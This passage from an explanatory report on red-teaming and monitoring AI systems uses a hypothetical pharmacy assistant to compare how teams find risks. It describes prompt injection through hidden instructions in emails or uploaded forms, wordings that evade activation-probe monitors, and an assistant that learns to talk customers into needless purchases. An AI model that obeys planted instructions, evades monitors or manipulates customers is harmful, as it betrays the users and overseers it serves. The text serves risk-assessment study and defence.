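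OpenAI has a fair case for not tracking persuasion, but a much weaker one for leaving it off the research list. The company created that list for abilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and adding persuasion would have committed the company only to further study. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own o3 model, asked to assess the decision, recommended at least that much. The recommendation is sound, though a model's opinion is weak evidence for it.

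Because of the EU code, OpenAI's published plans now cover persuasion again, but they set no level of persuasive ability at which the company must add safeguards. Monitoring after release may catch organised campaigns, but it is less suited to persuasion that looks like good service. Suppose the pharmacy rewards its assistant for sales, and the assistant learns to talk anxious customers into supplements they don't need. The customers thank it, nobody complains, and no threshold applies. Someone would have to play an anxious customer before launch to find out what the assistant tries to sell.

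## How do red teams choose where to look?

Playing an anxious customer to see what the assistant tries to sell is a small example of *red-teaming*, which means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it behave harmfully. The testers, known as the red team, may pose as criminals or as ordinary people in trouble, and AI models now do some of the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, unlike a fixed set of test questions. It also warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

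Suppose the pharmacy chain's red team has time for 1,000 test conversations before launch. It could divide them using a list of harms, rely on experts' judgement, follow up on earlier failures, or use software to plan the tests. Most real teams combine these methods.

### Working from a list

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One of them, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Another worked in a team of four at a social media company. Each member had a different set of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond those keywords.

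A keyword list makes the work easy to divide up and check afterwards, but keywords identify dangerous inputs poorly. The chain's list would surely include "overdose" and "sedative" but not "yes, the usual", which can also be dangerous.

Many teams also take their lists of harms from somebody else. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with collections of test prompts. Ten reused existing collections and, with them, the original creators' categories of harm, which they rarely questioned. A large collection can also cover less than its size suggests. One participant said that a collection with more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few.

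Choosing prompts from a collection implicitly ranks harms. One participant mostly used prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. That view is reasonable, but it was only one researcher's, and it determined what got tested. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single messages, so they would miss failures that depend on the earlier conversation, such as a wrong answer to "Can I take two?" Most participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so companies' habits may differ.

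A team can instead build its list from what people type. One participant sorted real conversations with a chatbot into six kinds of risk, while another fixed 22 categories before testing began. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, but that sorting real conversations depends more on the judgement of whoever does it.

### Starting from the consequences

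Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, relies more on expert judgement. Like a hazard analyst, the team starts from possible harms and works backwards, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). It anticipates those harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

The first question saves effort, because a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need testing for that danger. The second directs effort to where mistakes matter, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. If the pharmacy chain used one model for both its assistant and its advertising, most of the 1,000 tests should go to the assistant.

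Microsoft's testers also play people who mean no harm, including users who are grieving or thinking of hurting themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most research assumes an attacker. A tester who plays a tired parent is much more likely to find the problem with the adult account than one who plays a thief.

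The team also examines the system around the model. In one product that processed video, the weakness was an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testers who studied only the model's answers would have missed it.

Microsoft uses automated tools to run many variations of a test and estimate how often a failure recurs, but people still decide which risks come first. People also judge answers in specialised subjects. An AI judge can usually recognise hate speech, but it would take a pharmacist to notice that a dose is wrong.

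This advice is sensible and comes from people with a lot of practice, but it is a team's account of its own work. It includes no comparison showing that starting from consequences finds more serious failures than working through a list.

### Pressure from the rest of the organisation

Experts can use their judgement only if their employer lets them. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding threatens the launch. One tester's team found a flaw in a weather-prediction system, and the *blue team*, the staff who defend the system, had no way to repair it. Managers, who the tester said "want the blue team to win," ordered the attacks to stop.

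Red teams often lack the standing to resist. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Regulation does not necessarily help, because it can direct attention to whatever regulators penalise. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably go after the worst. Few of the testers interviewed drew on user research, and the testers gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

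Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, but the incentive would exist in any company where a manager's launch date depends on the test results. The pharmacy chain could reduce it by having the red team report to the head pharmacist and by starting the tests while the assistant's design can still change.

### Following earlier failures

A team can also use its results to choose where to test next. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that does this automatically. One AI model writes a test, the system under test responds, and another model judges the response. CART first tries every category on its list. It then runs more tests in categories that have produced serious failures, while returning to those where the results are still uncertain.

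To balance these aims, it uses *Thompson sampling*, a statistical method for choosing between options with unknown rewards. In the standard version, the software keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category, draws one rate at random from each range, and tests the category with the highest draw. It usually picks categories with frequent failures, but it sometimes picks those with few tests because their ranges are wide.

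Suppose the chain runs ten tests on herbal supplements and sees three failures, then runs ten on children's doses and sees none. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the next test has only about a 4.5% chance of going to children's doses. Ten clean tests are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The method would therefore be neglecting children's doses, where a mistake could kill, on the basis of very little evidence.

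CART's scores include severity, but this helps only after testing has found a failure. A category whose tests have all passed will presumably get a low score, however severe a failure there would be. As with its reviews, the chain would work better if it guaranteed a minimum number of tests, at least for the most severe regions.

Zhang and colleagues report that CART found more failures than replaying fixed prompts in every system where they compared the two. They caution that this result describes what testing finds, not how often failures occur in use. Changing which models wrote and judged the tests also changed what CART found.

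### Software that plans its own tests

CART chooses between categories. *AutoRedTeamer*, a system that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, describe, also works out what a category contains. Given a label such as "hate speech", its *risk analyser* has a language model do the following:

1. Divide the category into components, such as coded language or the targeting of a particular group.
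2. Think of settings where each component might appear, such as social media, news commentary or a workplace.
3. Pair each component with concrete scenarios and the harmful result to expect if the model fails.

Another part of the system turns these pairs into test prompts. A memory of what worked before then guides how it revises them.

For the category "children's doses", the analyser might list risks such as confusion over a child's weight and combining two medicines that contain the same ingredient. It might then generate possible users, such as a grandparent, a school nurse, and a parent logged in to their own account. A pharmacist could produce the same list, but the software can do it for hundreds of categories in an afternoon.

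Zhou and colleagues ran the software on 314 categories from an existing list of AI risks. Its tests succeeded 90% of the time against one small model from Meta, compared with 21% for prompts people wrote for the same categories. Among the successful prompts in a few categories, the software's were about as varied in meaning as the human-written ones.

The 314 categories still came from outside the system. One component replaces any test that has drifted from its original category. This keeps the tests on topic, but it could throw away a dangerous failure that fits no category on the list. The researchers acknowledge that the system may overfit to the weaknesses of one model and give developers a false sense of security.

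Eleven of the red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews date from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have improved since.

### What the instructions change

Whoever does the testing, somebody has to write the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how much those instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions vary along 13 dimensions:

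| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or detailed categories |
| Expertise | None required, or licensed professionals only |
| Target | A chat window, or a working agent with tools |
| Rules of conduct | Strict limits, or orders to ignore ethics |
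| Role | Writing prompts only, or judging and reporting too |
| Scoring | A simple flag afterwards, or a score after each attempt |
| Format | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Limits | 30 minutes to two weeks, or a set number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester alone |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to safety, and reward signals for software |

Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may therefore have almost nothing in common in what they tell the testers.

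The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm, at three levels of detail. The domains were harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For physical harm, the low level named only the domain, the medium level specified loss of life, and the high level added instructions for making a particular poison.

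This gave 45 instruction sets. The same model followed each set to write 100 attack prompts, refined them with a standard automated method and sent them to five target models, making 22,500 attempts. Of the responses, 20,812 were usable. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

| Domain | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
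|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Overall, the success rate was lowest at medium detail. It rose again at high detail only because of the psychological harm domain. In the other two domains, it fell as detail increased.

Success also varied with the length and content of the instructions. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium-length ones 14.9%, and long ones 19.2%. Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may make the attacking model itself more likely to hold back. They found the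 same main patterns when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

To compare these influences, Feffer and colleagues modeled the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A typical change of domain shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, a change of domain would raise it to about 20% and a change of model to about 21%.

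### Is coverage a design decision?

From this, the researchers conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". They argue that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover. This is certainly true, but it hardly takes an experiment to show it, because a team told to look for hate speech won't spend time checking medicine doses for children.

The experiment measured success rate, which is different from coverage, the share of a region, or of a list of regions, that the tests have sampled. A tester who finds one weakness and repeats it in 100 different wordings has a 100% success rate but learns much less than one who tries 100 separate topics and finds five unrelated failures, a 5% success rate. The study's main results don't count distinct failures, so they don't show which instructions led to the wider search.

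The comparison between domain and model is also less striking than it looks. Changing the domain changes the task, so some of the difference may reflect which harms the models guard against best. Switching between the five original templates is closer to a change of wording, and it shifted the odds by only about 1.16 once the statistical model had accounted for examples and definitions. The five target models were also rather alike, since three came from one developer and two from another. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the same system succeeded on 96% of prompts against one model and 28% against another. With targets that different, the choice of model would probably have mattered far more than the domain.

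Instructions also explain little of the variation in results. Their measured properties (detail, length, examples and definitions) account for about 6% of it (R² = 0.062), and adding the domain, the template and the target model brings this to about 10%. Low figures are normal when each attempt can only succeed or fail, and by the same calculation the choice among these five models explains only about 2%. So instructions matter here, but the researchers' phrase "strongly shape" overstates their effect.

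Some of the individual findings are even less certain. Each domain had only one named target at each level of detail, so the low success rate for the poison may reflect how well models guard against that poison rather than the effect of detail. Only two of the five templates included examples, and only two included definitions, so something else in those templates could explain the apparent effects. One AI judge scored everything and treated mild and grave harms alike. The attackers were also AI models, and the researchers say their simulations can't replace studies of human testers.

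The experiment does support the narrower claim that instructions change how often an automated tester succeeds, by enough that success rates obtained with different instructions are not comparable. Feffer and colleagues therefore want teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions. The pharmacy chain should also record how many of its 1,000 tests fell in each region. If it asks only for "dangerous medical advice" and the red team finds little, that may be because hardly any of the tests concerned a child.

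### When known categories yield less

Each round of red-teaming also changes what the next round will find. Developers repair the reported failures, so later attacks in the same categories succeed less often. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of testing and repair to achieve this. But a falling success rate can mean either that the system has become safer or that the developers have fixed only its responses to the kinds of inputs their testers tend to use.

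Suppose the red team gets a dangerous answer in 20 of 100 conversations about children's doses. The developers add a rule that makes the assistant ask for a child's weight whenever a message mentions a child. The rule prevents 95% of the failures in the testers' conversations, because testers nearly always mention a child, but only half of the failures among real parents, who often don't. In the next round, the red team finds one failure in 100 conversations, while dangerous answers to parents fall only from ten a month to five.

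A team that follows past success would now move its tests elsewhere and miss the remaining five. It might also fail to notice if a later update broke the new rule. A team that works from a fixed list keeps testing the categories that the developers have already strengthened and never tests regions missing from the list.

Ren and colleagues interviewed people who had seen versions of this. One manager told testers to skip any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. Another interviewee said testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

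The experiment on instructions offers some indirect evidence that developers have concentrated on the best-known dangers. Of the three domains, physical harm had the lowest success rate for every target model, which the researchers think fits developers' focus on weapons and similar dangers. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but about 5% of the time when they specified loss of life or the poison. The experiment measured success at only one point in time, so it doesn't show success falling as defences improved. The judge may also have been stricter about what counted as success for physical harm.

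The chain can keep its old tests to check that repairs still work, but it also needs testers who haven't seen the repairs. Stelling and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms beyond those specified. If newcomers with different instructions succeed much more often than the original team, the repair was too narrow. A new tester playing a parent might type "how much paracetamol for a fever?" The assistant would give the adult dose without asking who it was for, because the rule is triggered by a word the parent didn't use.

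## How is a written concern made recognisable to software?

The developers wanted the assistant to ask for a child's weight in conversations about children's doses, but the software could only check for words on a list. Hazard analysis and threat modelling also produce written descriptions of regions, which software can't apply directly. Nobody can count, sample or review the conversations in a region without a way to decide whether each one belongs there. Before the pharmacy chain can aim 300 reviews at children's doses, software has to pick out likely candidates from 1,000,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues' slicing functions do this for images by returning 1 for those in the region and 0 for the rest. In practice, whatever the function marks with a 1 gets the extra oversight, and this may differ a good deal from the region described in the document.

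The function can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an input in the region that the function doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is an input outside the region that it does flag. Whether an input belongs to the region doesn't depend on how well the assistant answers it, so a question about two sedatives belongs to its region even if the assistant handles it perfectly.

### Rules and proxy signals

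The simplest border is a rule on *metadata*, the facts recorded alongside an input, such as the time, the device and the account's history. For example, one of the chain's fraud regions covers a change of address followed within a week by an order for a controlled medicine. A programmer can write this rule as a single database query, which will make almost no errors because the chain records both events.

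A rule-based monitor can check only conditions that are recorded in the data. Dario and colleagues built monitors for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The system's operational design domain required clear daylight and no fog or rain. The images came with the aircraft's position and angle but no information about the weather, so the rule-based monitor checked position and angle but not weather. The researchers added a second monitor, which compared properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and a third, which examined the model's internal state. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images that the model got wrong, but they also rejected images that it got right, which made up 31% of the whole test set.

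When the relevant fact isn't recorded, developers use a proxy signal, an easily measured feature that tends to go with the region. For children's doses, the chain might look for a phrase such as "my daughter", a body weight under 40 kilograms, or a medicine that comes as a syrup. Adults who can't swallow tablets buy syrup too, so the syrup signal raises false alarms. Flagging a conversation when any one signal appears misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms than requiring two.

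### Probes that read the model's activity

A developer can instead train a classifier on examples that somebody has labelled as inside or outside the region. A large language model makes a good classifier, but having one read every conversation is expensive. A *probe* is far cheaper because it reuses work that the assistant's own model has already done. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every *token* (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe averages these over the conversation and computes:

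score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the averaged list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from the labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, a category close to a general safety-critical region. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples, then trained several kinds of probe on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and dialogues. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation used by the larger classifiers.

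The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Some dangerous requests scored lower when they were humorous or came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The probe had also learned from some training examples to associate words like "minor" with low stakes, so "minor wound" could mislead it when the situation was serious. Like a keyword list, a probe can therefore be misled by individual words, although it depends on them much less.

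A newer probe does much better on a narrower subject. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used about a million labelled passages to train a probe that updates its score at every token. With both thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. On isolated requests, which were unlike most of its training data, the probe caught 78.7%.

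Both teams left out the hardest cases. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, from both the training and test data. Alfano and colleagues had a model label passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and they excluded any passage the answers didn't settle. This is reasonable for training, but it means the published scores describe only the clearer cases. The chain would have to decide whether a question about a 15-year-old who weighs as much as an adult belongs to "children's doses", and a probe would learn whatever the labellers decided.

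The chain would also have few examples before launch. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten examples of the rare class. Adding many ordinary examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Extra rare examples written by a language model also helped, but performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number. They tested only spam and dishonesty, and questions about dangerous doses may be harder. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would operate improved it significantly, and a pharmacist could label that many in an afternoon.

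Training can't make the parent on the adult account detectable, because a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain anything about the world that the input lacks. Gao (2026) sets out this argument formally in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

### Where the threshold puts the border

Probes and most other classifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a conversation counts as inside the region. Lowering the threshold captures more of the conversations that belong in the region, along with more that don't.

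Researchers often summarise a classifier by the probability that it scores a random case from inside the region higher than a random case from outside. Gao combined a probe with a word-based classifier on McKenzie and colleagues' task and got 0.957 on this measure. Gao then fixed one threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5% and another for 10%. Despite the high score, the first threshold caught only 64% of high-stakes cases and the second 74%. Gao had set both cautiously, using 69 ordinary cases, and the actual false-alarm rates were about 0.7% and 2.3%.

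Here is what those rates would mean for the 500 monthly conversations about children's doses, if they carried over to the pharmacy:

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Children's doses caught | 321 | 371 |
| Children's doses missed | 179 | 129 |
| False alarms | about 6,600 | about 23,200 |

Loosening the threshold finds 50 more families but adds more than 16,000 false alarms. If staff read 2,000 flagged conversations at random, about 90 would concern a child with the stricter threshold and about 30 with the looser one, compared with only one in a random sample of all traffic. Staff would do better to start with the highest scores. The false-alarm rates are rough, since they appear to rest on two and seven cases out of 302.

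A probe can also rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Gao tested another probe on whether an agent would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. It had a ranking score of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. If an agent takes ten steps and the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, about 40% of harmless tasks will set it off at least once, assuming the steps are independent.

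Where to set the threshold depends on what happens when a prompt is flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that informed the probes now used to detect cyberattacks in Gemini. The researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The weights apply to rates, not individual cases, so they don't necessarily favour convenience over safety. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a percentage point of false alarms would affect 10,000 times as many prompts as a percentage point of misses. The weighting would then treat one missed attack as equal to 1,000 false alarms.

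At the pharmacy, a flag takes up three minutes of somebody's time, but a flag that blocks an answer could leave a patient without help. The chain might reasonably use a low threshold for review and a much higher one for blocking. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system where the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model gave fewer weighted errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

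The border between flagged and unflagged inputs can also shift while the threshold stays the same, and attackers will look for wordings that go unflagged. One type of probe missed 10% of harmful prompts when they were short and 88% when they were surrounded by very long passages of computer code. A redesigned probe reduced the second figure to 3%, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

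### Choosing driving scenes by risk

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, followed the whole route from a written concern to a set of chosen test cases. The name stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and the study, from August 2026, concerns software that detects pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. Hüger asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to propose dangerous conditions for city driving, cut the list by hand, and gave each remaining region a weight:

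weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Exposure is how plausible the condition is on the road, and detectability is how easily the software should cope with it. These roughly correspond to share of inputs and failure rate in the risk formula given earlier. Overreliance, which that formula doesn't include, raises the weight of conditions where a good average might lead people to trust the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of all the regions it belongs to.

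Hüger scored 1,000 images and selected the 200 with the highest scores. For comparison, Hüger also drew 200 at random and chose 200 by a simple hand-written rule. The study reports the regions as percentages, which convert to these numbers of images:

| Region | Proxy signal | Weight | All 1,000 | Random 200 | Guided 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near or behind a vehicle | Detected person close to a detected vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
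| Night | Low brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Small box around a detected person | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd | Number of detected people | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

In the last row, exactly 100 images count as blurred because Hüger set the threshold for blur at the least sharp tenth of the collection.

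The main result is the share of chosen images that revealed a critical failure, which was 34.0% for the random set, 35.0% for the hand-written rule and 98.5% for the guided set. Most of the guided set's advantage follows from the definition of a critical failure, which requires both that the detector missed a pedestrian *and* that the image belongs to a listed region. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no listed region and had a risk score of zero. The expected share for a random sample was therefore at most about 37%, even if the detector had failed on every image. The guided set came entirely from the other 366 images, so its maximum was 100%.

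A random 200 images would include about 73 from listed regions, and 68 of Hüger's revealed a failure, which is about 93% of the expected 73. By that estimate, drawing 200 at random from the 366 would also have scored about 93%, so the weights and the ranking account for only about five percentage points of the improvement, and the tags for the rest. This measure excludes missed pedestrians in the other 634 images, although those failures are the most likely to reveal a region missing from the list.

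The detector's miss rates support the same conclusion. It missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set, 94.7% in the set chosen by rule and 87.3% in the guided set, so it found a larger share of pedestrians in the supposedly harder images. Hüger warns against reading this as better performance and notes that the guided set has more pedestrians and more images in which the detector found at least one. The second difference comes from the tags. Three of the six regions depend on tags for people found by the detector under test. If it misses everyone in a street, the image gets no tag for small pedestrians, crowds or people near vehicles, and will probably score zero. The method is therefore weakest at finding total failures. This small detector also missed nearly everyone, so almost any street with pedestrians would have contained a failure.

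Glare fell from one image in the random set to none in the guided one. An image with glare alone scores 0.11, while 249 images showed small pedestrians and scored at least 0.15, so the 200 places filled up before an image with glare alone could be selected. Hüger had weighted glare and blur lower partly because they were uncommon in these 1,000 images. That confuses how often a condition was photographed with how often it occurs on the road, and makes a gap in the data a reason to look less closely. Night kept a high weight, but the collection had only two night images, too few for any selection method to reveal much about night driving.

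GPT-5.5 had also suggested a region for pedestrians at crosswalks, but Hüger dropped it because none of the available signals could tag it reliably. The prompt had already required every region to be recognisable from simple signals, so dangers that are hard to tag had little chance of reaching the list.

Hüger acknowledges that night and glare remain poorly covered and that the paper's figures measure how productive the search was, not how safe the detector is. Hüger recommends adding random controls and a quota for each region. Quotas would have brought in the three glare images, and random controls would help with the 634 untagged images if failures outside the listed regions count.

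### Counting combinations in the air

European aviation guidance asks developers to show that their tests cover the complete operational design domain. If a few numbers describe every situation in that domain, a developer can divide the domain into cells and see which ones the tests have reached. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

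Dividing the difference in altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent into 32, and the time until the two aircraft are closest into 60 gives 192,000 combinations. The existing simulations had produced 1.97 million data points, but these fell into only 6,455 of the combinations, or 3.36%.

The researchers then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. With ten seconds left, an aircraft moving vertically at its maximum of 3,200 feet a minute can cover about 530 feet. If the two aircraft are more than about 630 feet apart, they can't come within the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. The researchers also excluded cases where the aircraft were already moving apart. The simulations had reached 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%.

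Coverage fell because the simulations had reached 3.9% of the combinations the researchers discarded, a higher proportion than of the ones they kept. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figures don't show a fault in VerticalCAS. The useful result is the list of 74,415 untested dangerous combinations, each of which an engineer can turn into a new simulation. Hüger's method can't produce such a list because it only sorts images already collected.

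A combination counts as covered if it contains at least one data point, even if the aircraft received the wrong advice there, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. The total number of combinations also depends on choices made before counting. The full description has two more variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which would bring the total to more than 55 million. The researchers reduced each of these to a single value, and the other aircraft flies level in their scenarios.

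That assumption affects which cases look harmless. An aircraft that is below another and descending moves away from it only if the other isn't descending faster. The exclusion is sound for level traffic, but even 100% coverage of this grid would leave out intruders that dive.

The pharmacy could draw up a similar grid for repeat orders: whether the prescription has changed, how long ago the last supply arrived (in four bands), whether the address is new, whether the device is new and whether the medicine is controlled. That makes 64 combinations, few enough to test them all. But if a hospital changed a dose and the change wasn't recorded, the chain's software would still classify the order as "prescription unchanged".

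### What is easy to tag gets the attention

In all these projects, which concerns became working regions depended partly on the available data. Crosswalks were removed from the driving list, the runway monitor did not account for weather, and the other aircraft flew level. None of the researchers argued that the omitted conditions were less dangerous. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe the same habit among developers choosing measures for test data, who use those "for which they have tool support" or that they know best.

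The pharmacy would face the same temptation. Its software can recognise a new address or an unfamiliar device almost perfectly, but it cannot tell that a question concerns a child if nobody mentions one, so a dashboard of flagged conversations would fill up with possible fraud. A manager reading it could easily conclude that fraud was the assistant's main danger. Keeping children's doses on the dashboard, marked "cannot detect reliably", would at least keep the manager from taking the lack of flags as a sign that there was no problem.

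Sometimes the chain can change the system so that it records the missing fact. If the assistant asks "Who will take this?" before it states any dose, a simple rule can use the recorded answer to identify children's doses, which no probe could do without that information. Some customers will find the question tiresome, and a few will answer carelessly. The chain can also redraw the region around something software can detect. The hazard analysis did this by choosing questions about doses where nobody has established who will take the medicine. That region is much larger than children's doses alone, so reviewing it takes more work, but it includes the parent who never mentions a child.

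Testing before launch doesn't need a detector in the same way. A tester who plays that parent knows the medicine is for a four-year-old, even if the software can't tell that from the words. The chain can therefore test a region it can't monitor, as long as somebody keeps the region on the list after the engineers report that they can't tag it.

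## What do the four methods flag in the same system?

Which regions reach the pharmacy's list in the first place depends partly on the method its staff use to look for them. Suppose four competent teams study the assistant separately, each with a different method. The chain has just made two changes. Customers can now upload a photograph of a paper prescription, and the assistant can reorder a medicine when it calculates that the customer is running out, without asking first. Here are four things that could go wrong:

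- A customer on a slow connection sees no reply, asks again, and receives two supplies of a sedative.
- Someone uploads a forged prescription.
- A lonely customer talks to the assistant every evening and over several months stops calling friends.
- The assistant reorders a medicine that the customer has stopped taking.

The table below shows what each team would probably find, though another team might fill in some cells differently. The last row is the earlier example of a request to break into the chain's prescription database, the kind of danger capability thresholds are meant to catch.

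| Region | Hazard analysis | Threat modelling | Capability thresholds | Red-team prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental double order | Flags it: the second order comes at the wrong time | Misses it: nobody intends harm | Misses it: a more able model should do this less | Flags it if a tester plays an impatient customer and the test system processes orders |
| Forged prescription | Flags it only if someone doubts that customers are honest | Flags it: a forgery gets the thief past the doctor | Misses it: the harm is far too small | Flags it if a tester's fake gets through |
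| Slow emotional dependence | Flags it only if the team counts lost independence as a loss | Misses it: there is no attacker | Misses it: the harm is gradual and partly repairable | Misses it: test conversations end too soon |
| Ordering without confirmation | Flags it if the team repeats the analysis after the change | Flags it for some attackers | Misses it: the model is the same as before | Flags it if testers get the new version with working tools |
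| Request to break into the database | Flags it only if the team considers attackers | Flags it | Flags it once the model can write working attack code | Flags it if the model complies |

### Where each method starts

Hazard analysis starts from a loss, so it can find the double order even if no one imagines a malicious user. But it does not examine harms missing from the list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and widened the usual list. For software that sets insulin doses, it counted reduced comfort and autonomy as a loss, alongside death and injury. If the pharmacy did the same, STPA's "wrong duration" form would readily lead analysts to consider an assistant that keeps a lonely customer talking night after night.

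They also added a kind of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. Ordering without confirmation fits this well, because the update removed the customer's "yes", which used to be a check on the assistant.

Threat modelling starts from an adversary, so it misses the accidental double order but would probably catch a deliberate one by a patient who wants extra sedatives. Blocking a second order while the first is pending would prevent both. A thief who has already logged in gains little from ordering without confirmation, because the thief could have typed "yes" anyway. The missing confirmation matters more when an attacker can't log in but can get the assistant to read text they wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who hides instructions in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant will obey them when it summarises the message.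 At the pharmacy, the instructions could be hidden in a form that the customer uploads, and the customer would have no chance to refuse the order.

Capability thresholds start from what a model can do. Allowing orders without confirmation, like allowing address changes, gives the same model more permission but no new ability. The rule from Hsu and colleagues would flag the change if the chain treats unconfirmed ordering as a more consequential class of action. The thresholds do poorly in the table mostly because they are meant for catastrophes.

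A red team that follows its past successes starts from an attack that worked, so it tends to find harms that show up within one conversation. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks problems that emerge from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. Emotional dependence is one such problem. The red team could test for it by having another AI model play a lonely customer for 90 simulated evenings, but somebody would have to think of that harm first.

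### Knowledge, cost and ranking

| Method | What the team must know | When it can start | Main cost | Result |
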